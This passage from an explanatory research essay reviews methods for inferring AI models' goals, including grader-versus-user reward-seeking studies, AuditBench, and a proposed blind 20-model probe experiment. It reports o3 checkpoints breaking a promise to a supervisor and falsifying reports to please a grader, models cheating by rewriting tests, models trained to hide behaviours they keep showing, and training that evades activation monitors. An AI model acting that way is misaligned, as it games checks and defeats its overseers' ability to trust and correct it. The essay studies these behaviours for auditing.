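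Their results also suggest that the model repeatedly rereads the task description and compares it with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read in the task description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. A lasting goal might not appear anywhere in the prompt, so a method that finds what the model rereads could miss it. The same problem affects *PRISM* (2026), which aims to recover a model's instructions from its activations with the prompt withheld.

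Sen Sharma and colleagues tried their method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. When a user complained about her husband, the decoded intention just before the reply leaned towards drastic action, while the original model's was more benign. These are individual examples, and the decoded intentions didn't always match the replies.

### Setting the grader against the user

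Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, inferred what models seek from their behaviour. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to please its user act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed about each party:

1. They generated thousands of synthetic documents saying that graders prefer one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
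2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

A model that follows the grader should switch styles between the two copies, and one that follows the user should switch in the opposite direction. Changing one belief at a time had not worked. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

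The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing model used the grader's preferred style 81 percentage points more often when the grader's and user's preferences conflicted.

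The results for the user-pleasing model were less clear. On three of the four sets of tasks, its behaviour slightly favoured the grader over the user. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its goal least well. Their explanation is plausible, but they could offer it only because they knew the intended goal. If the model had been unfamiliar, the same readings would have suggested that its goal was to please the grader.

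The researchers then studied checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish the work only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
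|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The grader's influence on neutral coding styles also grew over training on average across 14 sets of tasks, although the increase was uncertain in some of them. The balance between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become better at following anything in the documents.

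These results are strong evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended more on what it thought the grader rewarded. They don't show whether it wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The researchers also compared only the parties they named, and they acknowledge that an unmeasured party might matter more than the grader.

### An experiment with 20 models

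A full test of appraisals could borrow from these studies. Researchers would train 20 programming assistants from one base model, each with one of five goals chosen at random: a high score from the grader, the user's approval, the developer's approval, a working program, or finishing quickly. They would also train all 20 on the same ordinary tasks, where delivering a working program promptly serves every goal, until the models' answers looked alike. They would then check that each model acts on its own goal in new situations where the goals conflict. Højmark and colleagues' user-pleasing model shows why this check is needed.

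Next, they would write matched events for each pair of goals. In one event, the grader accepts a program and the user complains about it. In its counterpart, the grader rejects the program and the user praises it. Everything else stays the same, including whether the program works. Each event contains one piece of good news and one of bad news, so a probe that only counts pleasant words should respond similarly to both.

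The congruence reading for the first event minus the reading for the second is positive if the model's goal is a high score, negative if its goal is the user's approval, and roughly zero if it has neither goal. Five goals form ten pairs, and each goal appears in four of them. Suppose a model's goal is a high score, and the difference is 1 in favour of that goal in each of its four pairs and 0 in the other six. The average for a high score is then 1, and the average for each other goal is (−1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.25. The researchers would repeat the events with another assistant as the one affected, as in the tests of ownership, to check that the readings concern the model itself.

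The researchers would train probes for the three appraisals on further assistants with other goals, such as winning at chess, to avoid building any of the five goals into the labels. These assistants should share a base model with the 20, because a direction in one network's activations generally has no meaning in an unrelated network. A shared base may not be enough, since Gilg and colleagues' probe failed on a version of Qwen they had trained to be a sadist. The researchers should therefore use some of the extra assistants only to check whether the probes transfer.

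The people who infer the goals must not know which model has which goal. They would fix the layer, the token and the scoring rule in advance, and then name one goal for each model. Guessing gives 20 × 0.2 = 4 correct answers on average. The probability of getting at least eight right by luck is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 20, ≈ 0.03

Here X is the number of correct answers and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 20. Eight correct answers would be reasonable evidence that the readings contain information about goals, but the method would still be wrong about 12 models, which is far too many to rely on it in an audit. The calculation assumes that the 20 results are independent. If all the models with one goal learned it from the same examples, a peculiarity of those examples could make the answers about those models all right or all wrong.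 Each model therefore needs its own training examples.

Finally, the researchers would use steering to test whether the appraisal affects the models' behaviour. A model whose goal is a high score should respond to a rejection by changing the program, even if the user already likes it. If the researchers steer its appraisal of the rejection from unfavourable to neutral, the model should become more willing to leave the program alone. Steering by the same amount in a random direction should have little effect. Neutralising the appraisal should also change little in a model whose goal is the user's approval, because changing a program the user already likes would not serve that goal.

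### What appraisals would have to beat

The same 20 models would allow a direct comparison with simpler methods, as long as each method gets a similar amount of time and computing power.

Inferring goals from behaviour is a strong baseline to beat. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

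| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another language model to generate the varied inputs, and none required access to activations. Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models but, on average, hurt performance on models that had been trained more effectively not to confess. A method based on appraisals therefore has to outperform a well-organised set of prompts, not just chance.

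Asking the model takes less work, but the results are uneven. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes models' reports of their own learned behaviours as unreliable without training, and introduces a small add-on that trains models to report them. When *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this add-on on eight other fine-tuned models, the report rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00.

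A model's written reasoning can reveal its goal, as o3's sometimes did, but it can also leave the goal out. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Testing on known-goal models could make the rival method of reading this reasoning look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues trained their known-goal models on reasoning rewritten to present pleasing the chosen party as an intrinsic goal, and a model trained that way may state its goal. The 20 models should therefore include some whose training examples contain no reasoning about the goal.

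Researchers can also look for the content of the goal directly. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), the planted objectives included promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. A feature connected with the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the analysis used complete transcripts, in which the models were already promoting the dessert, so a reader could have identified the objective from the text alone.

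*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a failure of direct probing. A classifier examined up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, but could not identify which task each had learned. The paper argues that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. Appraisal probes partly avoid this objection because they don't look for a stored description of the goal, but they still depend on models with different goals representing setbacks in a similar way.

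Twenty models would be too few to compare methods that perform similarly. Suppose the appraisal method identifies five goals that the best rival method misses, and the rival identifies one that the appraisal method misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the appraisal method would occur with probability 7/64, or about 11%.

### A goal that nobody listed

Appraisals could be most useful when nobody has thought of the true goal. Suppose another assistant wants conversations to continue. Researchers choosing from the five listed goals might pick the user's approval, because satisfied users often ask further questions. But they could also have the model read about thousands of ordinary events and sort them by the probe's readings. The most unfavourable events might include a delighted user saying thank you and leaving, as well as an angry user giving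 up. A desire to keep talking would explain both readings, but a desire for approval wouldn't explain the first.

Someone still has to notice what the events have in common, and AI auditors often failed at this step in *AuditBench*. One model cheated by writing the expected test answers into its programs. A tool revealed features in this model related to the format of programming problems, but the auditors kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

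Natural language autoencoders don't need a list of goals either, and they describe what they find in words. But a description that mentions a grader doesn't show whether the model aims to win the grader's approval, aims to avoid the grader, or has merely registered its presence. Researchers could use the autoencoder to suggest goals, then use matched events to test which outcome the model evaluates favourably. Appraisals would be more useful in this role than as a replacement for the other methods.

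### How the test could mislead

Goals that researchers train in may be easier to read than goals a model acquires naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, while naturally acquired goals may be more diffuse. The training method made a large difference even among their artificial models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession.

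A test should therefore include several kinds of training. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning to pass programming tests. Both learned to cheat by changing the tests. Nobody had shown them documents about seeking reward, so they are closer to natural cases. The average behavioural shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. If appraisal probes work, they should detect a larger change in the gpt-oss-120b model.

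A probe could also detect that a model has read about a goal, whether or not the model pursues it. Researchers could control for this using the model from Marks and colleagues, which after its first stage of training had read about the 52 biases but had not yet practised exploiting them. They could compare this first-stage version with the finished model and with a version trained on unrelated documents. A content probe might find reward-model biases in both the first-stage and finished versions, but an appraisal probe should respond more strongly to high and low scores in the finished version.

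The list of candidate goals could omit a model's real goal, and a scoring rule that always picks from the list would hide the mistake. The researchers should secretly add some models whose goals are not on the list, and some with no trained goal, and allow the answer "none of these". If the method confidently assigns one of the five listed goals to most of the added models, its correct answers about the other 20 are less trustworthy.

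If developers find an unwanted goal and train the model until the probe no longer detects it, they could change the signal while leaving the goal in place. *AuditBench* found a similar effect when models were trained not to confess: they admitted their hidden behaviours far less often but continued to show them. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes attacks that train models to alter their activations and evade monitors. Even without an attack, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that a fixed probe can become outdated as training changes the model's representations. Developers should therefore keep some probes and matched events out of training. Afterwards, they should train a new probe and check what the model does when its suspected goal conflicts with its instructions. If it still gives up a working program for a higher score, it probably still has the goal, even if the original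 probe no longer detects it.
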